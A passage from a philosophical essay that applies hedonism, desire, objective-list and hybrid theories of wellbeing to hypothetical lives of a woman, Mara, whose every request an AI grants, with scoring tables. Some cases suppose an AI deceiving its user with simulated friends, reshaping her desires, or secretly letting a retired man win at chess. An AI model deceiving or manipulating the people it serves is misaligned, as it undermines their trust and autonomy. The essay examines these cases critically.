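Someone could receive both pleasure and texture without doing anything, so they would add little to the passive Mara's achievements. Artificial purpose would help more. For example, the AI might set her a hard problem in hull design and refuse to give her the answer, at her request. Other people can also supply a purpose. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an arrangement in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb matters to somebody. He finds this gimmicky and thinks a sporting competition that a whole community cares about is a more natural version.

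Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift a year from now, you would only have to follow the programme to lift it, and whoever missed the fewest sessions would win. If people had robot bodies, the winner would be whoever had bought the best one.

The first of these cases damages achievement less than it seems to. On Bradford's account, the lifter still does something difficult and does it competently, even if everyone knows the result in advance. The prediction does remove suspense, which matters for enjoyment. The robot body is a more serious threat to achievement, because the strength that lifts the bar is hardly the lifter's own.

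Social entanglement avoids both problems. If Mara's grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, the AI can't do it for them, however capable it is. A friend who wants to hear from Mara also wants something only she can give. These are real needs that nobody invented to keep her busy. But the defence assumes people still care about one another, and the AI in the created-desire and lowered-desire lives has removed much of that care.

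Alexander is most enthusiastic about places where utopia has been suspended, an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing. A climber who falls into a crevasse there can't call for rescue. Mara wouldn't need anything so drastic, because she could sail alone after asking the AI to save her only if she was drowning.

### Why these goods?

Critics complain that the list is arbitrary, and ask why it includes friendship and knowledge but not fame or good hair. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere, and that hedonists can't say anything very informative about why pleasure is good for us either. To test a possible addition, such as beauty, he suggests imagining two people with exactly the same goods and then giving it to one of them. If she now seems better off, it may belong on the list. An item already on the list can be checked by giving one of the two more of it and seeing whether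 that makes a difference.

Reichlin is not satisfied with this, because anyone who distrusts intuitions will distrust the results of the test. He argues that the goods on the list have something in common after all, which is that they are desirable. For him, something is desirable if it meets five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome and enjoy it, even if they hadn't wanted it before.
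3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefits can come to appreciate them.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

On this view, the near-universal desire for friendship is evidence that friendship is good for us, though wanting it doesn't make it good. Revenge doesn't count as a good because its satisfaction soon fades. Healthy people seldom think about their health, but it still counts because they notice at once when they lose it. Reichlin lists friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, since it rarely lasts.

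These conditions give odd results for AI. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, and expected to mourn only the loss of a pet more, so the companion meets the fifth condition for them. It seems to fail the third, because the relief from loneliness didn't build up, and people given a warmer chatbot in the trial of warmer and colder ones were no better off emotionally. But these findings cover only weeks of use and current products. If a future companion gave most people lasting satisfaction, it might qualify for the list under Reichlin's test, even if no conscious being returned their affection.

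Reichlin's reason for doubting pleasure also doesn't apply to Mara, whose pleasure lasts for sixty years. His conditions are about what most people are like now. He bases them on human nature, particularly the fact that we are social animals, whereas Bostrom imagines a future in which human nature is "fully malleable". If an AI changed most people as it changed the lowered-desire Mara, few would want friends or miss having them. Reichlin could insist that the test applies only to people as they are today, but he would need a further argument that friendship is still good for people who have been changed in this way.

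Even in ordinary cases, the conditions don't fully settle which goals count as achievements. Reichlin allows stamp collecting but not counting blades of grass, because he thinks a goal must have a recognisable place in human life. Many people will agree with him, but this requirement seems to be one more intuition about which goals are worthwhile.

### People whom the goods leave cold

Railton thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that what is good for someone might fail to engage him. Crisp's R, who enjoys none of her successes, would do well on most of Hooker's list. Griffin faced the same problem with people who are unmoved by accomplishment, and he said that they lack understanding. Skelton objects that this answer is as insensitive to individual differences as the objective lists Griffin rejected.

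Fletcher answers by choosing goods that already involve a favourable attitude. You can't be someone's friend without being fond of them, or achieve a goal without having aimed at it. Happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue also involve caring about something or approving of it. So nobody can have a life full of these goods and be indifferent to all of them. On this view, the AI couldn't improve life for the Mara with lowered desires by surrounding her with people she doesn't care about.

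Reichlin objects that caring about a friend is different from wanting friendship. A man might make a friend without looking for one and want that friend to be happy, though friendship has nothing to do with his deepest desires. But Railton required only that a person's good engage him, and a man who is fond of his friend surely meets that requirement.

A bigger gap in Fletcher's answer is that it covers only the goods someone has. Mara with lowered desires has no friends and doesn't miss them, but an objective-list theorist still says she would be better off with some. Reichlin's own answer is more useful here. He predicts that most people who don't want friends would come to value them if they tried having some, as shy people often do. If Mara spent a summer in good company and was sorry when it ended, she would no longer have reason to feel that the theory had imposed a foreign standard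 on her.

The prediction fails if the AI has also removed her capacity for fondness. Reichlin accepts that some people will never warm to a good on the list, but says it remains a good. A hybrid theorist would say the good doesn't benefit her unless she enjoys it. Objective-list theorists can appeal to an example Thomas Nagel gave in 1970, of an intelligent man whose brain injury reduces him to the condition of a contented infant. He doesn't mind, and he wants only a full stomach and a dry nappy. Most of us still think something terrible has happened to him. The Mara with lowered desires has lost less than he has, but in much the same way.

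### Weighing the goods

Fletcher deliberately leaves open how much each good counts. They might all count equally, or a life might need at least some friendship to be good at all, whatever else it contains. Hammerton, in a review, criticizes Bostrom for a similar gap, because Bostrom suggests that rich experience could make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh the two.

To see how much this matters for Mara, we can score her whole life out of 10 on each of Hooker's goods, using invented numbers and weighting the goods equally at first.

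| | Participating | Deceived | Created-desire | Lowered-desire | Passive | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Knowledge | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Achievement | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Friendship | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Autonomy | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 39 | 16 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 37 |

The comparison life is far better than the deceived, created-desire, lowered-desire and passive lives. This doesn't depend much on the weights, because the comparison life scores higher on everything except pleasure, where it is only one point behind. On these figures, pleasure would have to count more than 18 times as much as each of the other goods before any of those four lives scored higher overall, and giving pleasure that much weight would be close to hedonism.

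The weights matter more for closer comparisons. If achievement counts more than three times as much as each of the other goods, the deceived life ranks above the passive one, because the deceived Mara at least works hard at something. If some friendship is necessary for a good life, the deceived life is not a good one, whatever else it contains. An objective-list theorist may reasonably say that some lives cannot be ranked exactly. People choose between an interesting job abroad and a dull one near their friends without a formula, and often think neither choice would have been a mistake.

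In Griffin's theory, the balance among the goods depends on each person's desires, capacities and skills. This is sensible for a musician deciding how much time to spend with her friends, but it would be risky for Mara, because an AI that can change her desires could shift the balance towards whatever it can most easily supply.

If the participating life was always open to her, the lowered-desire Mara has lost at least 39 − 12 = 27 points, although she has never had an unpleasant day. The participating life does well on the list. It scores below the comparison life only on achievement, because the AI makes Mara's work a little easier. If that matters to her, she can ask the AI to help less.

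## Hybrid theories

An objective-list theorist says that friends would be good for the lowered-desire Mara even if she felt nothing for them. A hedonist says that her sixty years of soup are worth 480. Many people find both claims hard to accept, and hybrid theories are meant to avoid both. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, describes how philosophers arrive at them. Someone who notices that people can want worthless things moves towards a list of goods. She then worries that a list may have no connection with the person it is applied to, and moves back. A hybrid theorist keeps the objective-list idea that some things are more worth having than others, and the hedonist idea that nothing does a person much good unless she likes it.

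### Adding, requiring both, and discounting

There are several ways to combine enjoyment with worth. The simplest is to add them:

wellbeing = enjoyment + worth

This is really an objective list with pleasure on it. Woodard doesn't class it as a hybrid, because each component counts for the same amount whether or not the other is present. Stricter theories require both:

wellbeing = enjoyment × worth

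Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a worthless thing does a person no good however much she enjoys it, and neither does a worthwhile thing that she doesn't enjoy at all. Other theories start with enjoyment and discount it when something is wrong with its object:

wellbeing = enjoyment × discount factor

Some hybrid theories multiply the value of a pleasure by a factor that is 1 if its object is real or worthwhile, and less than 1 if it isn't. According to Mathison's *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), these theories may reduce the value of a pleasure to nothing but never make it bad for the person who feels it.

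The table gives scores for three afternoons, with enjoyment and worth each rated out of 10. Enjoyment of a worthless object counts for one tenth as much. The columns use different scales, so totals can be compared only within a column.

| Afternoon | Enjoyment | Worth | Adding | Requiring both | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting grass with delight | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Building a difficult boat without enjoyment | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
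| Building a simple boat with some enjoyment | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

A theorist can also add the two components and then give a bonus for the combination. If the bonus is the product of the two components, the afternoons score 8, 8 and 24. Woodard thinks this is closer to the central idea of hybrid theories than requiring both components is. Hybrid theories need only hold that each component counts for more when the other is present. G. E. Moore called such combinations organic unities, because the value of the whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

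Multiplying enjoyment by the worth of its object can produce awkward advice. Heathwood imagines rewarding a friend with a concert. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, whose music we can suppose is worthier. If her enjoyment would be 10 for Madonna and 4 for Davis, and the worth of their music is 0.3 and 0.9, Madonna scores 3 and Davis 3.6. We should apparently send her to the concert she would like much less. Woodard replies that a hybrid theorist can give more weight to enjoyment. A worth of 0.5 for Madonna's music would reverse the result, but the theorist would then have to say how much worthier Davis's music is.

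### Parfit's suggestion

In Parfit's version, quoted at length in Hurka's *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019), a person has to both have and want knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty. Parfit thought hedonists had missed this because of a mistake in reasoning. They ask whether knowledge or beauty would be good for a person who got no enjoyment from it, answer that it wouldn't, and conclude that only the enjoyment was good. This assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. The same reasoning would show that a car's speed comes entirely from its petrol, because the car stops when the tank is empty.

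Parfit wrote that each component has "little or no value" without the other. If one component alone has no value, we have to multiply the values of the two, and a life of pleasure alone may be worth nothing. Hurka calls this a radical hybrid. If one component alone has little value, we can add a small value for each and a large bonus for having both, which Hurka calls a moderate hybrid.

In either case, the person has to enjoy the good thing itself. Hurka imagines someone who reads poetry without pleasure while enjoying a piece of chocolate. She has a worthwhile activity and a pleasure, but she isn't enjoying the poetry. Similarly, if the AI explains the spring tides while Mara is happily focused on her soup, she doesn't get the combined good of enjoying what she understands.

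### Enjoying what is good

Shelly Kagan explored a stricter theory in *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009). As Woodard sets it out, a person is well off if and only if her life contains objective goods and she takes pleasure in having them. Robert Adams had defended a closely related view, "enjoyment of the excellent", in 1999. His example of a Channel swimmer shows that the pleasure can come after the activity. She may be cold, tired and anxious for most of the crossing, but she enjoys having swum the Channel if she savours it afterwards.

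Kagan requires a proper connection between the pleasure and the good, and Hurka thinks it plausible that the good must also cause the pleasure. The participating Mara meets this requirement if her friends and boats keep her feelings at 8. But suppose the AI adjusts her brain each morning so that she would feel an 8 whatever happened that day. Her pleasure then doesn't depend on her friends, so even her participating life may do her little good on Kagan's view, although nothing would look wrong with her feelings or her friendships.

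For the passive version, we also need to know what makes a good part of her life. The AI builds the boats and writes to her friends, and she looks on with pleasure. All figures here are invented. Suppose that in the passive and participating lives, boats and the estuary give her 3 of her 8 points of pleasure a year, friends give her 3, and bodily comforts give her 2. In the comparison life, comforts give her only 1 point. Real friendships and her own boats have a worth of 1. Comforts have a worth of 0.5, because Kagan suggests that sensory pleasure may always be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body.

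| | Participating | Comparison | Passive, if the goods must be her own doing | Passive, if appreciating them is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and the estuary | 3 × 1 | 3 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 3 × 1 |
| Friends | 3 × 1 | 3 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 3 × 0.5 |
| Bodily comforts | 2 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 |
| Total for a year | 7 | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Total for 60 years | 420 | 390 | 60 | 330 |

The passive life is worth 60 or 330 depending on whether receiving and appreciating can be ways of enjoying the good. Kagan is inclined to say that they can. He describes stopping to admire a grove of redwoods that he neither owns nor grew. If their beauty is an objective good and he enjoys it, perhaps he is better off. Hurka thinks this is hard to reconcile with the idea of a person's own good, and with Kagan's earlier claim that wellbeing depends only on what the person is like in herself. The passive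 Mara does much worse under Joseph Raz's hybrid theory. For Raz, wellbeing is mainly success in worthwhile goals, and a goal that is met without the person's efforts doesn't add to it.

Kagan's generosity seems right for the boats, since a beautiful hull can be enjoyed by looking at it, and most people who love paintings have never painted one. It is less convincing for friendship, because Mara has to be somebody's friend to enjoy being one, so she gets only half credit for friendship in the table. With full credit, her life would score 420 and tie with the participating life. Her life scores higher than the comparison life if her friendships count for more than about 0.83 of full credit.

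### Pleasure in things that aren't so

Fred Feldman proposed a truth-adjusted hedonism, in which pleasure counts for less if the person takes it in something false. The adjustment applies only to pleasures that are about something, which fits his view of pleasure as an attitude. It can apply to Mara's pleasure that Tom is fond of her, since he may not be, but not to the pleasant warmth of her room, because a sensation of warmth isn't true or false.

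Suppose half of the 480 points in her deceived life come from simulated friends, boats and customers, and that these pleasures count at one tenth. She scores:

240 + (0.1 × 240) = 240 + 24 = 264

For simplicity, we can treat all pleasures in the comparison life as having real objects, so it keeps its 420 points. It was 60 points behind on simple hedonism and is now 156 ahead. It would stay ahead under a milder discount, as long as false pleasures count for less than 0.75 of their full value. At 0.75, the deceived life would also score 420, since 240 + (0.75 × 240) = 420.

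The ranking is more sensitive to how much of her pleasure is false. If 10% of it is false instead of half, and false pleasure still counts at one tenth of its value, the deceived life scores 432 + 4.8 = 436.8 and ranks higher. The two lives tie at about 14%. So a woman who mostly enjoys music and good weather would lose very little if all her friends were fakes, because on Feldman's theory the loss depends on how much pleasure she takes in them. Many people will think her loss is larger than that.

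The size of the discount is also hard to justify. Mathison contrasts the deceived businessman, whose family only pretend to love him, with a runner who believes he finished nineteenth when he finished twentieth. Both are wrong, but only the businessman's pleasure seems to deserve a heavy discount. Many people also take comfort in religious beliefs that may be false. If a widow's beliefs are false, a heavy discount would imply that most of the comfort they gave her did her no good, which is a harsh conclusion.

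The theory looks even stranger when applied to pain. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, though she is only asleep. If we discount feelings based on false beliefs, his grief wasn't nearly as bad for him as it felt. Mathison finds this unbelievable, and so do I. A truth-adjusted hedonist can discount only false pleasures, but then has to explain why truth matters for joy and not for grief. None of Mara's five satisfied lives contains grief, so this doesn't affect their scores, though it would matter if an AI could also deceive people with bad news.

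Three of those lives still score 480 after the adjustment for truth, because the coloured lights are there when Mara enjoys them, the soup is real, and the passive Mara knows who builds her boats. To lower these scores, a hedonist would also have to discount for worth. Fanciullo's dissertation describes a view of this kind, called objective hedonism, on which the worth of what a person enjoys affects how much her enjoyment contributes to her wellbeing. If half of Mara's pleasure in the created-desire life comes from the lights, and that half counts at one tenth of its full value, that life also scores 264.

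### Reality as an amplifier

We could instead count false pleasures at full value and real ones for more. In *A Theory of Bioethics*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) hold that enjoyment and the satisfaction of desires are both good for a person, and that reality increases their value. Enjoyment is better for her when it responds to something that is really the case, and satisfying a desire is better when the desire is rational and informed.

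They give no figure for the amplification, but it must be more than a third for the comparison life to score higher than the deceived one. At exactly a third, the comparison life scores 420 × 4/3 = 560, and the deceived life, with only its real pleasures amplified, scores (240 × 4/3) + 240 = 560. This is the same threshold as before, since counting real pleasures at 4/3 and false ones at 1 gives the same ratio as 1 and 0.75. Amplifying and discounting at the same ratio therefore rank Mara's lives identically. They can disagree when pleasures have to outweigh something that neither method adjusts, such as pain. A happy but deceived person with a bad back may have a good life on the amplifying view but a bad one under a severe discount.

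DeGrazia and Millum have a second way of counting the deception against Mara, because she wants real friends and doesn't have them. Like Nozick in his case of the deceived artist, they think false friends make a life worse even if the person never finds out. They exclude desires like the one about Parfit's stranger by counting only what would make sense in a story about the person's own life, as Mara's lack of real friends clearly would.

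This hybrid does not rank activities as worthwhile or worthless. DeGrazia and Millum doubt that improving at football is better or worse than improving at cooking, and they think informed adults have the greatest authority on their own good. The grass-counter could do very well by their standards if he enjoys counting and knows what else he could do.

Jennifer Hawkins also proposed a hybrid that combines feelings with informed preferences and leaves out objective worth. In her theory, there is a point below which people feel so bad that their judgment is distorted, as when a depressed woman thinks everything in her life is worthless. Improving how they feel takes priority below that point, and their informed preferences take priority above it. Mara's feelings are at 7 or 8, presumably far above the point, so Hawkins would use Mara's informed preferences to judge between the comparison life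 and the deceived one. The extra point of pleasure would matter only as much as Mara would want it to if she were informed.

### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

Sumner adjusts for deception according to how the person herself would respond to the truth. He identifies wellbeing with authentic happiness, which means being satisfied with one's life, both in judgment and in feeling, while being informed and autonomous. In his sense, a person is informed if she knows enough that further facts wouldn't change how she feels about her life. If learning about the simulations would devastate the deceived Mara, her life is going much worse than she thinks, but if she wouldn't mind, the deception doesn't lower her wellbeing. Feldman would apply the same discount in both cases.

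Sumner leaves the size of the adjustment to the individual because he thinks people can judge the same past differently without either being mistaken. He was religious as a young man and later stopped believing in God, but he didn't conclude that his religious years had gone badly. Someone else might decide that they had been a waste.

Mathison finds a flaw in Sumner's adjustment. Suppose Mara rates her life 8 but would rate it 2 if she knew the truth. Sumner puts her at 2 the whole time, which implies that she is no worse off once she finds out, even though she is now distraught. Mathison suggests adjusting by only half the difference, so that Mara would be at 5 while deceived and fall to 2 on finding out. This is more believable, though he grants that there may be other reasons to dislike the rule.

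An AI could also get round the information test by teaching Mara not to care whether her friends are real. Sumner's autonomy test is supposed to prevent this, and a person can't waive it by saying that she doesn't mind. In the created-desire and lowered-desire lives, Mara judges her life by standards that came from the AI, so her satisfaction isn't authentic. Mathison reports that Sumner regards such a person's wellbeing as undefined rather than zero, because we would have to use her own verdict and she has none. We then can't calculate how much value Mara has lost in the two lives where the AI has changed her most. Yet Sumner himself requires a theory of wellbeing to cover every life.

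He could impose a fixed penalty for lacking autonomy, but he rejects standards that come from outside the person. It is also unclear whether to adjust a person's own assessment up or down. One of Mathison's examples is a prince raised with such expensive tastes that he thinks an excellent dinner is a disaster. The prince is surely doing better than he says. But a cheerful man who joins a gloomy cult and learns to think his life is going terribly is at least as badly off as he says.

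The autonomy test may also exclude too many people. Sumner applies it to a woman who was taught from childhood that worship is the only source of genuine happiness. But everyone's values come partly from other people, and if that made values inauthentic, nobody would have any wellbeing. Sumner can reply that autonomy is the ability to examine one's values critically and choose among them, whoever supplied them. Mara's uncle left that ability intact, but an AI that made her unable to doubt the lights would damage it.

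This reply handles the clear cases, but strict religious schools, patriotic families and children whom nobody encouraged to ask why fall in between. Autonomy is a matter of degree, so Sumner's theory needs to allow for partly authentic satisfaction.

### Small pleasures and missing desires

The most common objection to theories that require both components is that one alone seems to do some good. Woodard quotes an example from Brad Hooker in which Ajay has some success in worthwhile goals. Somebody then introduces him to a drink that he can savour before bed, or he starts having very pleasant dreams. He is surely now slightly better off, though he has achieved nothing new.

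Kagan can count the drink, since he thinks sensory pleasure is enjoyment of a good body. This answer also matters for the lowered-desire Mara. If soup and warmth had no worth, multiplying would give her sixty contented years a score of zero, the same as sixty years in a coma. If bodily comforts are worth 0.5 and all her pleasure is of that kind, she scores 240. But some harmless pleasures aren't bodily. If a man delights in counting grains of sand and never gets bored, his pleasure isn't enjoyment of a good body. Yet it is hard to believe that he would lose nothing if he went on counting without the delight.

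The opposite case is a worthwhile thing that the person doesn't enjoy. Alexander Sarch imagines two people who, because of a genetic condition, can't feel pleasure or pain. One achieves many remarkable goals, and the other watches paint dry. If wellbeing is enjoyment times worth, both lives score zero, though the achiever's life seems better for her. Kagan replies that the achiever's life may be going well even though she isn't well off. If this distinction is sound, he can explain why her life impresses us, but Sarch's point was that she herself seems better off.

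A person may also lack any desire for something that would do her good. William Lauinger calls this criticism the missing-desires objection and, according to the PhilPapers guide to hybrid theories, answered one form of it in 2013. Suppose a man doesn't care about his health. On a hybrid theory that requires him to want it, being healthy is not in itself good for him, which many people find absurd. A hybrid theorist can say that the theory rarely gives this result because hardly anyone is so indifferent, but an AI could make such people common.

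On such a theory, friends would not benefit the Mara who no longer wants them. But a hybrid theorist still finds a large loss when comparing her actual life with the best one open to her, in which she kept her desire for friends and had them. The loss began when the AI removed that desire. To make it up to her, the AI would have to help her want friends again as well as find some.

In *A Robust Hybrid Theory of Well-Being* (2021), Wall and Sobel argue that purely objective theories are unconvincing because they leave out the person's own attitudes, and that many prominent hybrids give those attitudes too small a part. But they don't make a favourable attitude a condition of every benefit, and they think hybrid theorists should relax that requirement. Their later essay *Hybrid Goods* (2025) applies the idea to single goods such as friendship. Part of the value comes from objective features,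 and part from favouring attitudes that are "warrantless", meaning roughly that they need no justification, like a preference for mint over vanilla.

A theory of this kind could allow that friends would do the Mara with lowered desires some good now, and much more if she came to like them. It could also allow that her preference between two equally good friendships matters. But hybrids are more complex than subjective theories, which, as Raibley observes, explain wellbeing without relying on any other kind of value.

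### Whether the combination adds anything

Hurka argues that hybrid theorists misdescribe their own view when they say it joins something subjective, such as pleasure, to something objective, such as knowledge. The pleasure has to suit its object, as delight suits a good poem. Pleasure in chocolate doesn't combine with reading poetry, however great the pleasure is. Whether a pleasure suits its object is an objective matter, because a reader's delight suits a good poem even if she has no opinion about whether it does.

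Hurka uses unpleasant feelings to show that the extra value comes from how well a feeling fits its object. A man who is ashamed of a malicious wish has a fitting feeling. If combining a good thing with fitting pleasure has extra value, combining malice with fitting shame should have some too, even though shame is unpleasant. In the hybrid theory Hurka finds most plausible, both components are therefore objective goods, and the one that seemed to be pleasure is a form of virtue.

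This changes how much each component seems to be worth alone. Hurka imagines Tiger Woods playing superb golf only for the money. Woods enjoys the sunshine and the green fairways as much as he would if he were paid to count the grass, but he takes no pleasure in golf itself. If an achievement has no value unless the person loves it, his life is no better than it would be if he counted grass for pay, which Hurka finds hard to accept. Hurka also thinks that Aristotle's delight in his physics was good, although much of the physics was wrong, because Aristotle was delighted by what he took to be knowledge.

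If Hurka is right about Aristotle, one tenth is too low for the deceived Mara. Her affection for her simulated friends is as generous as affection for real ones would be. But Hurka would count real friendship as a separate good, which she lacks. So adding up the goods can explain why her participating life is better, without a bonus for combining them. Hurka claims only that it is hard to find a case that requires the bonus, not that he has refuted it.

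His criticism is weaker against warrantless attitudes. A taste for mint, unlike delight in a poem, can't suit or fail to suit its object, so if such tastes affect wellbeing, they aren't really objective goods. Wall's *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (2025) treats the role of warrantless attitudes as the mark of a subjective theory. By that standard, Wall and Sobel's hybrid does have a subjective part.

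Hurka's criticism matters most where one component is very large and the other is almost missing. If we only add the components together, an AI could make up for everything the lowered-desire Mara lacks by giving her enough pleasure in soup. Hurka suggests that we could resist this without a hybrid theory by making the value of each good depend on how much of it a person already has. Someone rich in pleasure and poor in knowledge would then gain more from a little knowledge than from a great deal more pleasure. An enormous amount of pleasure might still outweigh the missing goods. To rule that out, we would have to cap what pleasure can contribute alone, or require some of the other goods before a life counts as good.

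## Where the verdicts differ

The table compares each of the five versions of Mara's life with the comparison life, using the scores from earlier sections. In the hybrid column, wellbeing requires enjoying something that is both real and worthwhile.

| Version | Simple hedonism | Simple desire theory | Informed-desire theory | Objective list | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating | Better | Better | Better | Better, unless achievement far outweighs the other goods | Better |
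| Deceived | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse, unless she takes little of her pleasure in the fakes |
| Created-desire | Better | Depends on how strongly she wants the lights | Depends on whether full information would revive her old desires | Worse | Worse |
| Lowered-desire | Better | Worse if we add up her satisfied desires, better if we take the proportion | Worse, if friendship can still move her | Worse | Worse |
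| Passive | Better | Better only if she wants just the results and the friends are really hers | Depends on whether she would want to do things herself if she were informed | Worse | Worse, unless friendships that the AI keeps up count almost in full |

### Who disagrees about which life

Everyone prefers the participating life except an objective-list theorist who gives achievement more than three times as much weight as any other good. So the table doesn't support the idea that a life must go badly if an AI grants every request in it.

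Hedonism is the only theory in the table that does not count the deception itself against the deceived life. The other four do, but their verdicts are not independent. Informed-desire theories developed from the simple desire theory, and hybrids borrow from objective lists. All four also assume that facts a person never notices can make her life worse, so if that assumption is false, all four are wrong about the deceived life. Heathwood's 2006 theory, which we did not include, would have given the same verdict as hedonism because it counts the desires that a person believes are satisfied.

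Desire theorists disagree mostly with one another about the created-desire life. The simple theory favours it if the AI makes her want the lights strongly enough. Someone who counts only global preferences, or only desires that would survive full information, may reach the opposite conclusion.

The verdicts on the lowered-desire and passive lives depend on two kinds of detail. Some are facts about Mara that we could learn by getting to know her, such as whether friendship can still move her, or whether she wants to build boats or only to have them. Others are choices within a theory that no information about Mara would settle, such as whether to add up satisfied desires or take the proportion of desires that are satisfied, and whether appreciating something good is a way of having it.

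### Four questions to ask of any satisfied life

Most of the cells in the table depend on the answers to four questions:

1. Are the things she cares about real? A hedonist has no need to ask this unless the answer affects how she feels, but for everyone else in the table it decides most of the deceived row.
2. Would her desires survive full information, and would she have them if the AI had not steered her? Desire theorists need the answer for the created-desire and lowered-desire lives. It also matters to an objective-list theorist who counts autonomy.
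3. What does she do herself? This matters for achievement, for any desire to do something rather than have it done, and for hybrids that require a person's own activity.
4. How much better could she feel? For a simple hedonist this is the only question, and it also matters to anyone who counts pleasure among other goods.

The second question combines two tests, whether a desire would survive full information and whether it came from the AI, and they can give different results. Mara's love of the lights may survive full information, but she has it only because the AI gave it to her. The orphan monk's wish to stay in the monastery didn't come from an AI, yet it might not survive a month in the garden. Mara's love of the lights is more suspicious than the love of boats she owes to her uncle because the AI that has to satisfy the desire also chose it, and chose one that was easy to satisfy.

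The questions are also useful for much more ordinary lives than Mara's. Suppose a retired bus driver, Idris, plays chess every evening against an AI that secretly lets him win about half the time. The games are real and he chooses his own moves, but he wrongly believes he has become a strong player. He has loved chess since school, so the AI didn't create the desire. A hedonist would ask only whether he might be happier at the chess club. A desire theorist would ask whether he wants to be good at chess or just likes a close game. If he had asked the AI to go easy on him, he would have no false belief, and the hedonist and the desire theorist would have much less to disagree about.

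### Excellent and still far short

A version of Mara's life can be better than the comparison life but still far from the best life she could have. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all call the participating version excellent. But suppose the AI could also have given her one of the things in the table below, and she never thought to ask for it.

| What she could also have had | Lost, on simple hedonism | Lost, on simple desire theory | Lost, on an objective list |
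|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings at 10 instead of 8 | 120 out of 600 | Nothing, if days at 8 were all she wanted | 2 out of 41 |
| Harder boats to build, with no change in her feelings | Nothing | Nothing, unless she wanted harder boats | 2 out of 41 |
| Another 60 years of the same life | 480 out of 960 | 1,920 out of 3,840 | A great deal, though the list has no yearly score |

The theorists roughly agree about the extra years, because more years would contain more of whatever each of them thinks good. If those years were available, Mara's excellent life contained only half the good it could have, at least on theories that add up the good in a life. But the theorists disagree about the stronger feelings and the harder boats, and asking them whether her life was good would not reveal that disagreement.

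A hedonist can worry that friends and effort will crowd out pleasure, which is the reverse of the common worry that pleasure will crowd out better things. Suppose Mara could live only one of two lives. The comparison life scores 420 for pleasure and 37 on the objective list. The other is a life of bliss at 10 that otherwise scores the same as the created-desire life, so it has 600 for pleasure and 13 on the list. If she lives the comparison life, an objective-list theorist says she has lost nothing, because the life of bliss scores lower on the list. A hedonist says she has lost 180 points of pleasure, because the effort and the friends she is proud of displaced the bliss. If she lives the life of bliss, the hedonist finds no loss and the objective-list theorist finds a loss of 24.

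So a rich and demanding life can still involve a loss of value. Someone who admires such a life may want to say that the hedonist's sum leaves out something other than wellbeing.

### Meaning as a separate value

We can think that Mara's sixty contented years of coloured lights lack something without thinking that she is badly off. In her lectures *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) argues that lives can have a kind of value, which she calls meaning, that is distinct from both happiness and morality.

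Wolf begins with actions that neither happiness nor morality explains well. One example is staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter. Losing sleep isn't good for her, and she has no duty to get the angle of the wings right. She does it out of love, and people act the same way for philosophy, gardens or the cello. On her account, a life is meaningful when a person loves things that are worth loving and actively engages with them, for example by making or protecting them.

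Wolf's main example is very close to Mara's created-desire life. In the Greek myth, Sisyphus must roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls down again. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought his life would then be exceptionally good. Wolf thinks it would still lack something desirable, because the rolling never achieves anything. She can imagine him finding it fulfilling only if he sees something in it that isn't there, or if the substance has dulled his mind so that he no longer notices how futile it is.

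Mara has no false beliefs about the lights, and we haven't supposed that the AI dulled her mind. Wolf might answer that in that case she is pleased rather than fulfilled. A perfectly ripe peach can give intense pleasure, but we wouldn't naturally call it fulfilling, because we find something fulfilling only if we see it as good independently of ourselves. Mara's 8 for feelings could reflect either pleasure or fulfillment.

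The passive Mara doesn't do well either, because Wolf thinks that recognising something's value and liking it are not enough without some activity. Kagan was less strict, and was inclined to count admiring a redwood grove as enjoying the good. The deceived Mara is active, but her friends don't exist. Wolf compares our interest in meaning to our interest in not being alone, which we can't satisfy merely by feeling that we have company. On Wolf's view, then, only the participating life and the comparison life have plenty of meaning.

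This depends on some things being more worth loving than others, and Wolf admits she has no satisfactory theory of what makes them so. She expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time is valuable. Friendship and boats pass that test easily. The lights are harder to defend, since as far as we know only Mara has ever cared about them.

If meaning is separate from wellbeing, Mara could lack it without being any worse off. A hedonist could then say that the deceived life is as good for her as the participating one but much less meaningful, and that the difference in meaning is why we would hate to see a daughter live it. Heathwood replied similarly about the grass-counter, but appealed to excellence and achievement instead of meaning. Value lost measures only wellbeing, so it would not include the missing meaning.

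Wolf separates meaning from self-interest in some passages, but in others she treats it as one ingredient of enlightened self-interest and uses it to argue against hedonism. She also thinks there may be no answer to whether a more meaningful life is better for the person than an easier one. Her example is a woman who adopts a child with severe disabilities. The woman may not care whether she is better off, because she is glad to have the child.

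### Meaning as part of wellbeing

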